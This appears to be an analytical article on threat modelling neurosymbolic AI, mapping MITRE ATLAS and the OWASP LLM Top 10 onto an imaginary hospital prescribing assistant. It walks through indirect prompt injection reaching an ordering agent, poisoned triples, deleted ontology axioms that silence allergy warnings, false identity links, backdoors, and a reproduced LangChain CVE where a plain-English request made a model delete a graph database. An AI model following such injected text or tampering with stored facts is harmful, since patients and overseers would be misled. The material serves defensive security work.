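# Threat modelling for neurosymbolic AI: extending MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP LLM Top 10 to knowledge graphs, ontologies and rules

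## What are neurosymbolic systems, ATLAS and the OWASP list?

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit symbolic knowledge, such as stored facts and logical rules. A neurosymbolic system might use a language model to extract information from documents and a separate program to reason over it. The approach appeals most in fields such as medicine and law, where mistakes can have serious consequences and someone may later have to explain how the system reached a conclusion.

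Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could misuse or break a system and what its builders should do about it. Two public catalogues support this work for AI. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes methods of attacking AI systems. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, ranks the main security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). Both were developed for neural models and the software around them. Neither organisation appears to have published an extension for knowledge graphs, ontologies and rules, so a mapping onto those parts is a synthesis, and any new entry in it is a proposal that neither organisation has adopted.

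### Facts, axioms and rules

A knowledge graph is a store of facts in which entities are nodes and relations are labelled edges. Each fact is a triple, written as subject, relation, object. A hospital's graph might hold these:

- (amoxicillin, is a, penicillin)
- (patient 17, has allergy to, penicillin)
- (patient 17, has order for, amoxicillin)

An ontology is a formal description of the classes and relations in a domain and of what follows from them. Each statement in it is called an axiom, for example that every penicillin is an antibiotic. Logicians write this as Penicillin ⊑ Antibiotic, meaning that the set of penicillins lies inside the set of antibiotics. Together with the first triple, the axiom implies that amoxicillin is an antibiotic. Nobody wrote that fact down, but it is an entailment because it follows from the graph and the ontology. A reasoner is a program that works out entailments.

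A rule is an if-then statement that derives a new fact or triggers an action when its conditions hold. The hospital could use this one:

*If patient p has an allergy to class C, and drug d belongs to C, and p has an order for d, then warn against d for p.*

The reasoner looks for values that satisfy all three conditions. It finds patient 17 for p, penicillin for C and amoxicillin for d, so it derives a warning. A pharmacist who doubts the warning can trace it back to one rule and three triples. This traceability is a large part of the appeal of symbolic methods.

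Soundness guarantees only that the reasoner's conclusions follow from its premises. The reasoner cannot check whether patient 17 really has the allergy. If someone deletes the second triple, the warning disappears and the program reports no error. Ontology reasoners usually treat a missing fact as unknown, whereas most databases and many rule engines treat it as false. A system that treats missing facts as false cannot distinguish a patient with an unrecorded allergy from a patient without one.

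### Ways to join the neural and symbolic parts

Designs differ mainly in which part feeds the other, and this largely decides where an attacker can get in.

In the simplest arrangement, a language model queries a graph. For example, a doctor asks whether patient 17 takes any antibiotics. The model translates the question into a formal query language such as SPARQL or Cypher, the database runs the query, and the model puts the result into a sentence. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which stored material is fetched and given to a language model as context for its answer. The facts stay outside the model, so staff can correct them without retraining it, but the model can still write the wrong query or misreport the result.

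A model can also build the graph by extracting entities and relations from documents and writing them as triples. In GraphRAG, a language model turns documents into a knowledge graph and then answers from that graph. If the model misreads a document, the error is stored as a fact and can affect many later answers rather than just one, as it would in a chat.

In other designs, a neural network turns images, sound or free text into symbols, and a reasoner draws conclusions from them. A camera system on a ward might read the patient's wristband, the drug name and the strength on the packet, and rules then compare all three with the order. The readings usually come with probabilities. If each of the three is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.95³, or about 86%, of cases. The conclusion is therefore less reliable than any single reading, even though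 the logic adds no error of its own, and an attacker needs to corrupt only one reading.

Finally, developers can train logic into a network's weights. They add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = data loss + λ × logic loss

The data loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the training examples, and λ sets how much the logic loss counts. For the axiom that every penicillin is an antibiotic, the logic loss could be max(0, P(penicillin) − P(antibiotic)). A model that gives a drug a 0.9 probability of being a penicillin but only 0.6 of being an antibiotic incurs a penalty of 0.3. The penalty is zero if the second probability is at least as high as the first. After training, the axiom exists only as a tendency in the model's weights, and no reasoner enforces it while the system runs. There is therefore no rule file for an intruder to edit or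 a defender to audit.

Working systems often mix these designs. The hospital assistant described next uses a model to build its graph, a reasoner to draw conclusions from it, and a second model to query the results.

### A hospital prescribing assistant

Suppose that a hospital wants software that reads patients' notes and the medical literature, warns about dangerous prescriptions and drafts new ones. The hospital is imaginary, though its components are ordinary ones:

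- source documents: clinical notes, letters from other clinics and journal articles;
- an extractor, which is a language model that turns those documents into triples;
- a knowledge graph of patients, drugs, allergies and interactions, with provenance for each triple (a record of where it came from, who added it and when);
- an ontology of drugs and diseases, which the hospital gets from an outside supplier and adapts;
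- a set of rules that pharmacists write and maintain;
- a reasoner that applies the ontology and the rules to the graph and derives drug warnings;
- an ordering agent, which is a second language model that queries the graph, reads the warnings and drafts orders;
- the hospital's ordering system, where a doctor reviews and signs each draft.

The graph, the ontology, the rules and the reasoner make up the symbolic layer. The two language models sit on either side of it. The parts meet at trust boundaries, which are points where data or control passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees.

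| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Why trust changes there |
|---|---|---|
| Documents to extractor | Free text | Strangers write the journal articles, and patients or other clinics supply some of the text in the notes |
| Extractor to graph | New triples | A model's guess becomes a stored fact |
| Suppliers and editors to ontology and rules | New releases and edits | One change can affect every patient |
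| Symbolic layer to ordering agent | Query results, warnings, text labels | A language model reads material that began as outside text |
| Ordering agent to ordering system | Draft orders | A model's output can turn into treatment |
| Staff to assistant | Questions and answers | Members of staff have different rights to see records |

These parts work together when, for example, a patient has a drug allergy. A note from 2019 records that patient 17 developed a rash and swelling after taking amoxicillin. The extractor reads the note and writes the triple (patient 17, has allergy to, penicillin). Years later, a doctor asks for an antibiotic for the same patient's chest infection. The agent drafts an order for amoxicillin, the reasoner derives a warning, and the agent proposes a different drug for the doctor to approve.

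If the extractor had instead misread the note as a remark about the patient's brother, the graph would record no allergy for patient 17. The reasoner would then raise no warning, and the agent would pass on the order marked as having passed the check. The error would enter at the second boundary in the table and cause harm at the fifth, even though the database, the rules and the reasoner in between all worked correctly. An attacker who could cause that misreading would not need to tamper with the reasoner.

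### The four questions of threat modelling

Security engineers commonly organise a threat model around four questions, starting with "What are we building?" For the hospital, the list of components and the table of boundaries give a first answer. That answer has to include routine parts, such as the nightly job that imports a new version of the drug ontology, because an attacker can use a path that the designers left off the diagram.

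The next question is "What can go wrong?" The team goes through the boundaries and asks what an attacker could send across each one, or what could cross it by accident. For example, a journal article could contain instructions aimed at the extractor, or an employee could delete an inconvenient rule. Catalogues such as ATLAS and the OWASP list are most useful at this stage, because they include attacks that the team might not have thought of.

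The third question is "What will we do about it?" The hospital might stop the extractor from deleting allergies, or require a pharmacist to approve any triple that would switch off a warning. It can also accept a risk, in which case it should record who made that decision and why.

Then the team asks "Did we do it well?" and tests the answers. It could plant a misleading note in a copy of the system that contains no real patient data and check whether the warning for patient 17 still appears. In a full threat model, the team does this for every boundary and again when the system changes.

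### How MITRE organises ATLAS

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. Its core is a matrix of tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an operation, such as getting into the system or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have sub-techniques. MITRE also publishes mitigations, which are measures against the techniques, and case studies of incidents and exercises.

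The July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS (2026) has sixteen tactics. Fourteen link to counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. These are Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration, and Impact. The two without a counterpart are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as poisoning the target model or training a stand-in for it. Most of the framework's structure therefore comes from conventional network security, and the AI content is mainly in the techniques.

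LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) is an example of a technique. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. The entry has three sub-techniques. In the Direct form, the attacker types the instruction as a user of the model. In the Indirect form, the model picks it up from another channel, such as a database or a website. In the Triggered form, the instruction stays inactive until a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets it off. The Indirect form is the obvious concern for the hospital's extractor, which reads articles by strangers. Each technique also has platform tags, drawn from Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise, that show which kinds of system it applies to.

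One technique can serve several tactics. An attacker may jailbreak a model, meaning get it to ignore its safety rules, to bypass its guardrails (Defense Evasion) or to make it use tools on the attacker's behalf (Privilege Escalation).

Analysts use the entries to describe an attack as a chain of steps. Someone who wants to harm the hospital's patients might study its research publications to learn how the assistant works (Search Open Technical Databases, AML.T0000), then hide an instruction in an article that the extractor will read (AML.T0051.001). This might get the ordering agent to use its ordering tool (AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0053), injuring a patient (User Harm, AML.T0048.003). The steps in between, where a false triple enters the graph and the reasoner draws a conclusion from it, are harder to match to entries. ATLAS does use the word "ontology", but in the technique Discover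 AI Model Ontology (AML.T0013) it means the range of outputs a model can give, such as the types of object an image classifier can detect, not a set of axioms.

Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity level, which grades the evidence for it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a friendly attack that tests defences) or a similar demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 release, LLM Prompt Injection as a whole is Realized, its Indirect form is Demonstrated, and Infer Training Data Membership, in which an attacker works out whether a record was in a model's training data, is Feasible.

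Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a new filter that sorts the matrix by maturity, so that defenders can tell emerging threats from established ones. The maturity levels grade evidence and don't measure how much damage an attack would do. They can also lag behind events. MITRE marks its entry for deepfake phishing as Feasible, even though it writes there that attackers have run extensive campaigns of this kind and cites a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. A team that filtered out everything below Realized would lose that entry. It is safer to use the levels to prioritise work than to decide what to leave out.

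The catalogue is growing fast. The September 2025 data release contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, that autumn. In August 2026, *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), from the security training and certification company EC-Council, listed 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 techniques probably include sub-techniques. If so, the comparable figure for September 2025 is 112, and the total rose by about half in eleven months. This is consistent with Cunningham and Dotter's report that the phase of work ending in April 2026 produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. Much of that expansion concerned agents and language models. MITRE now publishes a release every month, so a threat model that cites ATLAS should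 name the release it used.

### The OWASP Top 10 of August 2026

The OWASP list is much shorter than ATLAS. ATLAS breaks an attack into steps, while each OWASP entry describes a broad kind of weakness and ways to reduce it. The current edition is the third, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes, and came out at the start of August 2026. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by Invicti, which sells application security tools, compares the new ranks with those of the 2025 edition.

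| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Hostile instructions in anything a model reads, now including images, audio and stored memory |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Private or confidential data that escapes through the application |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Compromised models, training data, adapters and other parts from third parties |
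| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | False or harmful content in the data a system learns from or retrieves, and tampering with models, including through fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Cheap requests that set off expensive computation |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that people or programs act on |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 (as System Prompt Leakage) | Disclosure of system prompts, tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and other material not meant for the user |
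| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search indexes behind RAG and AI memory, which store text as lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Software that passes on a model's output without checking it |

Some of the moves reflect a change in how people use the models. Excessive Agency climbed three places because developers have given agents real tools and permissions, and the damage shows up in those agents' actions. Hidden Context Exposure replaced a narrower entry about system prompts. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with the OWASP project, passes on the accompanying advice that developers should assume an outsider can discover the hidden material and should keep passwords and access tokens out of it. Although OWASP widened its scope,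 Improper Output Handling fell the furthest, mainly because other risks had become more urgent.

OWASP used a new method to decide the order. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment, which OWASP (2026) said in its September announcement it had now tested against real incidents. According to Invicti, the community vote counts for three quarters of the weighting and the incident data for one quarter. Of the 7,714 incidents initially in the data, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. ReversingLabs, a software security company, cites the project's co-chair Steve Wilson and reports that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and that the team built automated classifiers to sort them.

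The practitioner vote and the incident data agreed fully on Sensitive Information Disclosure and differed most on two other entries, one of which was Misinformation. Practitioners ranked Misinformation near the bottom, while the incident data placed it near the top. It rose from ninth to seventh in the list. Invicti attributes the gap to the use of model output to drive tool calls and other automated steps, where a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. The misread allergy in the hospital would be an example that requires no attacker.

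By contrast, practitioners voted Prompt Injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone. The OWASP list attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams know the problem well and work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it, because a risk that seldom materialises would also leave few records. The choice of databases may also matter, since vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in named software products and may never include a successful injection against one company's private assistant.

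The weights alone do not explain Prompt Injection's first place either, if the project simply averaged ranks. Prompt Injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, would have scored no better than 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure, if it came second in both, would have scored 2 and ranked above it. The project must therefore have combined something finer than ranks, such as vote totals, or made an allowance for the defence effect, which Invicti gives as the main reason Prompt Injection stayed first. In either case, the order is an informed judgment about LLM applications in general. A hospital that runs an ontology and a reasoner would be unwise to read it as a measure of how often each risk will occur in its own system.

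OWASP limits the list to models that serve as components inside an application. A companion list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers models that act on their own, call tools and keep memory between sessions. The prescribing assistant contains both kinds, since its extractor is a component and its ordering agent can take actions. An appendix to the 2026 edition maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS.

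## Which symbolic parts do the two frameworks leave out?

ATLAS and the OWASP list cover the inputs and outputs of a symbolic layer well but cover its contents poorly. Documents going in and queries going out pass through a language model, and both catalogues have plenty of entries for attacks on language models. Neither appears to have an entry for a changed axiom, an altered rule or two patient records wrongly joined into one. An analyst can attach an existing entry to almost any of these, but that entry tends to describe a different attack from the one the defender has to stop.

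Joining records depends on identity links, which are triples stating that two names refer to the same thing. An example is (patient 17, same as, patient 408) for a man the hospital registered twice. The reasoner then applies every fact about one record to the other. Without the link, an allergy in the first record has no effect on an order under the second.

The table pairs eight parts of the symbolic layer with the closest entries in the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) and in the 2026 OWASP list. The pairing is a synthesis that neither organisation has endorsed.

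| Symbolic part | Closest ATLAS techniques | Closest OWASP entries | What the entries miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | Prompt Injection, Data and Model Poisoning | Little, except that the text becomes a lasting fact |
| Triples | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) | Data and Model Poisoning, Sensitive Information Disclosure | A false fact that creates or cancels other conclusions |
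| Identity links | RAG Poisoning, at a stretch | Data and Model Poisoning | Facts that move between records when someone joins or separates them |
| Axioms | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002) | Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning | New conclusions from facts that nobody touched |
| Rules | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | Supply Chain, Excessive Agency | A well-formed rule with a harmful condition |
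| Queries | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001) | Improper Output Handling, Unbounded Consumption | Little |
| Reasoner | Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) | Unbounded Consumption | Statements that are cheap to store and expensive to reason over |
| Explanations | Citations (AML.T0067.000) | Misinformation, Hidden Context Exposure | A correct derivation from a false premise |

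### Where the closest entries stop short

RAG Poisoning is the nearest match for a false triple. MITRE describes an attacker putting malicious content into data that a RAG system indexes, which then contaminates a later conversation. This fits when the ordering agent looks up patient 17 and reads a false fact, but less well when the reasoner runs overnight and omits a warning, because there is no conversation and no model reads the triple.

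Other entries cover less than their names suggest. False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) means hiding text inside one document so that a model takes it for a separate retrieved document, not inserting a false triple. Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059) covers attackers who want people to lose trust in a dataset and waste effort repairing it, whereas someone who deletes an allergy from the hospital's graph needs the hospital to keep trusting the graph. Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), which MITRE revised on 31 July 2026, applies to data for training or fine-tuning a model, so it covers the graph only if the hospital also trains a model on it.

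The best match for rules is Modify AI Agent Configuration. MITRE's examples include replacing an agent's knowledge sources and switching off settings that require human oversight. This technique would cover an intruder who points the ordering agent at a different set of rules. It fits less well when an employee uses the normal editing screen to add one exception to the allergy rule, because the agent's configuration doesn't change.

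The Citations entry is more relevant to explanations than its name suggests. It is a sub-technique of LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation, in which an attacker makes a model's answer look trustworthy. In one variant, the model correctly cites data that the attacker supplied. A reasoner's trace can have the same flaw. If the graph contains a forged triple, the trace will cite it accurately, and the pharmacist who checks the reasoning will find every step valid.

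The OWASP entries apply more widely because they describe broad kinds of weakness. Data and Model Poisoning covers data that a system retrieves, which can include a triple or an axiom. However, the list has an entry for the numerical indexes that many RAG systems search, but none for a graph that a program queries by exact names and relations.

MITRE's platform tags have a similar gap, since none of the four used on techniques up to AML.T0090 refers to symbolic software. A hospital team that filters the matrix by platform can choose Generative AI for the extractor and Agentic AI for the ordering agent. The reasoner is neither a model nor an agent, so it would have to go under Enterprise, together with general techniques such as Valid Accounts (abusing someone's real login) and Exploit Public-Facing Application.

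Searching the data file for the word "ontology" doesn't help either, because in Discover AI Model Ontology (AML.T0013) it means only a model's range of outputs. Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) uses "class ontology" in the same sense. MITRE notes that an attacker might learn this range from repeated queries, a configuration file or the documentation. Repeated queries would also work at the hospital. Someone with access to a test account could draft orders for one drug after another, note which ones set off warnings, and reconstruct part of the drug ontology. They would also learn which fact or axiom a given warning depends on, and therefore what to remove.

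### Is an extension needed?

One can reasonably argue that the two frameworks don't need extending, because a knowledge graph is a database, a rule is code and a reasoner is a program. Security teams already restrict who may edit databases, review code changes and keep backups, and these measures protect a drug ontology as well as a payroll system. ATT&CK already has a sub-technique for attackers who alter records, Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001). ATLAS's description of the Impact tactic also allows for attacks after which "business processes can look fine".

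Surveys of attacks on AI tend to classify databases in the same way. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts the assets of a machine-learning system into five layers: data, software, storage, system and network. A knowledge graph would fit into the storage layer, next to other databases with familiar problems such as injected queries, weak authentication and badly made backups. Adding entries to ATLAS, which already has about 170 techniques, also creates work, because every team that uses it has to read each new entry and decide whether it is relevant.

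The case for an extension rests on how many patients a single change can affect. Suppose that the hospital has 400 patients with a recorded penicillin allergy, classifies amoxicillin and ampicillin only as aminopenicillins, and relies on one axiom from its supplier, Aminopenicillin ⊑ Penicillin, to connect the drugs to those allergies. An attacker who deletes patient 17's allergy triple removes the warnings for that patient, but one who deletes the axiom removes the warnings for both drugs for all 400 patients without altering any patient's record.

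This attack is harder to trace than a similar error in ordinary software. One wrong line in a billing program also changes every bill, and nobody has asked MITRE for a separate technique to cover that, but the programmers who own the program can find the error in it. In the hospital, a supplier wrote the axiom, a language model wrote the triples and pharmacists wrote the rule. The triples and the rule are still correct after the attack. A check of the supplier's digital signature will pass if the attacker removed the axiom before the supplier signed the release. A check for altered patient records will find none. Comparing the old and new ontologies would show the missing axiom, but possibly among thousands of legitimate edits, and the reviewer would have to work out what used to follow from it.

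When a neural network supplies the symbols, the system is also exposed to *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a model satisfies the rules while getting the underlying concepts wrong. Suppose the ward's camera system misreads a packet of amoxicillin as erythromycin, an antibiotic that is not a penicillin. The axiom that every penicillin is an antibiotic still holds, so a consistency check finds nothing wrong, and the allergy rule never fires. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes the interface between the neural and symbolic parts as an additional target, and raises the possibility that an attacker could exploit such shortcuts to corrupt a model's reasoning while its output still looks consistent. The concern is theoretical at that stage of the paper's argument, but neither a database check nor a code review would catch such an attack.

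On balance, the sceptics are right that the two frameworks already cover most of the ways into a symbolic layer and many of the defences, but their case is weaker on consequences. This supports adding a few entries on axioms, rules, identity links and the triples that feed a reasoner, rather than creating a separate catalogue for neurosymbolic AI. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) points out that there is no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model, so it would be hard to show whether even these few additions help teams find more of the flaws that matter.

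### A test for new entries

An analyst can treat a threat to the symbolic layer in four ways: use an existing entry as it stands, reinterpret one, propose a sub-technique, or leave the threat to ordinary software security. Under a proposed test for choosing between them, the analyst compares the threat with its closest existing entry and checks whether the attack requires a different access point, mechanism or defence.

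- **Leave it to ordinary software security** if the attack would work in the same way on a conventional program. A thief who logs in with a pharmacist's password and edits a rule needs no new AI entry for the login. The same goes for hostile text that ends up inside a database query. CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses that MITRE maintains, already describes that flaw (CWE-943), and the usual remedy is to pass such text to the database as a value and never as part of the command.
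- **Use an entry as it stands** if all three answers are no. An instruction hidden in a journal article for the extractor to read is indirect prompt injection, whatever the extractor does with its output.
- **Reinterpret an entry** if only the access point differs. When the ordering agent reads a false triple and believes it, the attack is RAG Poisoning with a triple in place of a document. The same measures help, such as limiting who can write to the store and keeping provenance.
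- **Propose a sub-technique** if the mechanism or the defence differs. The deleted axiom arrives by a route that ATLAS already covers, a compromised supplier. But the harm comes from conclusions that no longer follow, and the hospital needs a defence that the existing entry gives it no reason to build: running the reasoner on the old and new releases and comparing the results.

The most important test for adding an attack to a catalogue should be whether it needs a different defence from the existing entries, because people consult a catalogue to find out what to do. If the measures listed for an existing entry would stop the attack, a new entry would only give it another name.

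One event may need more than one label. For example, suppose a false triple moves patient 17's allergy to his brother. The ordering agent may read the triple and draft a bad order, which is RAG Poisoning reinterpreted. The reasoner may also use the triple to cancel one warning and create another, which is a different mechanism. An analyst who applies only the RAG Poisoning label will protect what the agent reads but omit the necessary check on what the reasoner derives.

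False identity links warrant a new sub-technique. The hospital could check the provenance of each fact about patients 17 and 408 and find nothing wrong, because every fact was true of the person it was first recorded for. It also needs to check the merger itself, for example by blocking links between records with different dates of birth.

Overloading the reasoner is harder to classify. Denial of AI Service covers inputs that force an AI system into heavy, useless computation, and a time limit is a sensible defence whether the input is a prompt or an axiom. Limiting the number of requests per user helps only against the prompt, because the axiom stays in the ontology and the reasoner processes it on every run. Reasonable people could call this a reinterpretation or a new sub-technique. The test doesn't settle such cases, but it requires anyone proposing an entry to name the missing defence.

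### Earlier extensions

MITRE has extended ATLAS in this way before. It worked with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, on the agent techniques it published in September 2025. The current data file contains seven techniques and seven sub-techniques with a creation date of 30 September 2025, from AML.T0080 to AML.T0086. In one sub-technique, Memory (AML.T0080.000), an attacker plants instructions or false preferences in the notes that a model keeps between conversations. Memory would pass the test above. The attacker may get in through ordinary prompt injection, but starting a new conversation does not remove the planted memory, so the defender has to inspect and clean the store.

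MITRE has also revised older entries. For example, it renamed the 2023 entry LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation and expanded its text to cover the tools that agents use, but kept its number, AML.T0053.

A more recent entry, Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), comes closer to rules and axioms. MITRE created it on 31 July 2026 to cover attackers who tamper with the templates and settings that are packaged with a model and determine what text reaches it. The model's weights stay the same, so a defender who checks only the weights will miss the attack. MITRE rates the sub-technique as Demonstrated. The entry shows that MITRE will include readable logic outside the neural network when that logic controls how the system behaves. A rule file has the same role in the hospital, and a proposal could use this entry as an example.

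ThreMoLIA connects the two catalogues without adding to them. It is a plan for a tool that uses a language model and RAG to draft threat models for applications that contain language models. In the background section, Jedrzejewski and colleagues place seven ATLAS techniques under four OWASP entries: injection, self-replicating prompts and jailbreaks under Prompt Injection; extraction of the system prompt and discovery of hallucinations under Insecure Output Handling; LLM Plugin Compromise under Insecure Plugin Design; and LLM Data Leakage under Sensitive Information Disclosure.

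The mapping quickly became outdated. It lists Sensitive Information Disclosure as sixth in the OWASP ranking, but that entry is now second. Insecure Plugin Design is no longer on the list, and extracting the system prompt would now belong under Hidden Context Exposure. When the mapping was made, ATLAS had 14 tactics and 58 techniques. Any mapping onto symbolic parts will become outdated just as quickly unless it names the edition of each catalogue and identifies OWASP entries by title as well as rank.

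The study by Foundjem and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about claims of novelty. They collected 93 threats, 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public record of harms involving AI) and 55 from research papers. Language-model agents running on GPT-4o extracted attack methods, vulnerabilities and life-cycle stages from more than 300 articles. The study reports several threats that ATLAS does not cover, including theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces, leakage of data that a model has memorised, and attacks that prompt a model to compare candidate inputs and use its answers to improve them.

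ATLAS already seems to cover at least two of these. Its Extract AI Model entry (AML.T0024.002), which dates from 2021, describes an attacker who queries a private model repeatedly and trains a copy on the answers. LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057), from 2023, includes leaks of information from a model's training data. The preference attack seems more likely to be new, although ATLAS's jailbreak entry now mentions algorithms that search for working prompts using only query access. Part of the disagreement may arise because the 26 ATLAS items were incidents, and an ATLAS technique can describe a threat well even if none of the catalogue's incidents involve it. Someone who proposes an entry for graphs or rules should therefore compare it with the text of the techniques, including those whose names seem unrelated.

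A threat left to ordinary software security may now be catalogued there as an AI technique. In its notes on ATT&CK v20, released on 13 October 2026, MITRE lists AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques among the additions to its catalogue for enterprise networks. Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, identifies two of them as Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), both under the Execution tactic. A Japanese trade report, 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開*, adds that the release also covers the theft of data through AI agents. ATT&CK makes direct and indirect injection separate techniques, while ATLAS treats them as variants of one.

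The US standards agency NIST is revising its own scheme for classifying attacks on machine learning. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 9 November 2026), arranges attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes mitigations and their open problems. Its keywords include data poisoning, evasion, privacy breaches, abuse, large language models and chatbots. The earlier NIST reports it builds on covered evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive models. For generative models, they covered supply-chain attacks, prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents.

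A scheme based on the machine learning life cycle needs some adjustment to fit a symbolic layer. Pharmacists write the hospital's rules by hand, so the rules have no training stage, and an analyst would have to substitute stages such as writing, release and reasoning. NIST is accepting comments on the taxonomy until 18 December 2026, so anyone who wants it to cover ontologies and rules can ask for that.

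Nobody appears to have published a threat model specifically for neurosymbolic systems. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* comes nearest, but it studies only backdoor attacks, in which someone plants hidden behaviour in a model, usually by poisoning a small part of its training data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research centre that works with industry, has built a knowledge graph of ATLAS and plans to use it to supply knowledge to an ATLAS AI agent. MITRE may therefore soon have a practical reason to take an interest, since a false triple in that graph could lead the agent to give defenders bad advice about attacks on AI.

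## How does prompt injection reach a graph or a rule?

Prompt injection reaches a symbolic layer through the language models around it. An attacker can make a model that writes database queries produce one that reads or changes more than it should. They can also get an instruction stored in the graph as ordinary text, such as a drug's description, where a model may later read it. The reasoner cannot execute such an instruction, because it treats the text as a string of characters. An injection can change the reasoner's conclusions only by changing the facts, axioms or rules it works from.

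Prompt injection can exploit rules in three ways. If the ordering agent's database account can delete patient 17's allergy triple, an injected query can stop the allergy rule from firing for him without changing the rule. Some systems store their rules in the same database as their facts, where the same account may be able to rewrite them. A rule can also pass text to a model. If each warning includes a message that a pharmacist typed, an instruction in the message field reaches the ordering agent every time the rule fires.

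### From a question to a harmful query

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, for decades. SQL is the standard language for querying databases made of tables. In an SQL injection, a program pastes a user's text into a query and the database runs part of that text as a command. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which passes the user's text to the database only as a value.

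A language model gets around this cure, because its job is to turn the user's text into code. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out that the attacker no longer needs to write any SQL, since the model will translate a plain-language request into a working command. The same applies to the graph query languages Cypher and SPARQL. In the hospital, an attack would run like this:

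1. Someone types a question, or the agent fetches a document to help answer one.
2. The program puts that text into a prompt, together with a list of the graph's labels and relations.
3. The model writes a query. If the text contained an instruction, the query may carry it out.
4. The program sends the query to the database under its own account.
5. The database checks what that account may do, which can be far more than the person asking may do, and runs the query.

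The model's mistake does no harm until the database runs the query, so a control between the model and the database can prevent that harm even after an attacker has manipulated the model.

The choice of query language affects the risk a little. A single Cypher statement can both read and write. SPARQL keeps changes in a separate language, SPARQL Update, so an administrator can refuse updates at the endpoint the agent uses. But an ordinary SPARQL query can still contact an outside server through its SERVICE clause, and could send data out that way.

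### The LangChain flaw and two later ones

LangChain is a popular library for building applications on language models. Its GraphCypherQAChain class answers questions about a graph by having a model write a Cypher query and then running it. MITRE's vulnerability record *SQL Injection in langchain-ai/langchain* (CVE-2024-8309, 2024) describes how an attacker could use prompt injection against version 0.2.5 to create, change or delete nodes and relationships, extract sensitive data, and reach other customers' data on a shared database.

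The attack takes little skill. *CVE-2024-8309* (2025), by the test-equipment company Keysight, reproduces it on a Neo4j graph database that held three employee records. The researchers made one request, in plain English, for a query that would delete everything. The model wrote the query, and LangChain ran it without checking it. The database connection had permission to delete, so all three records were lost.

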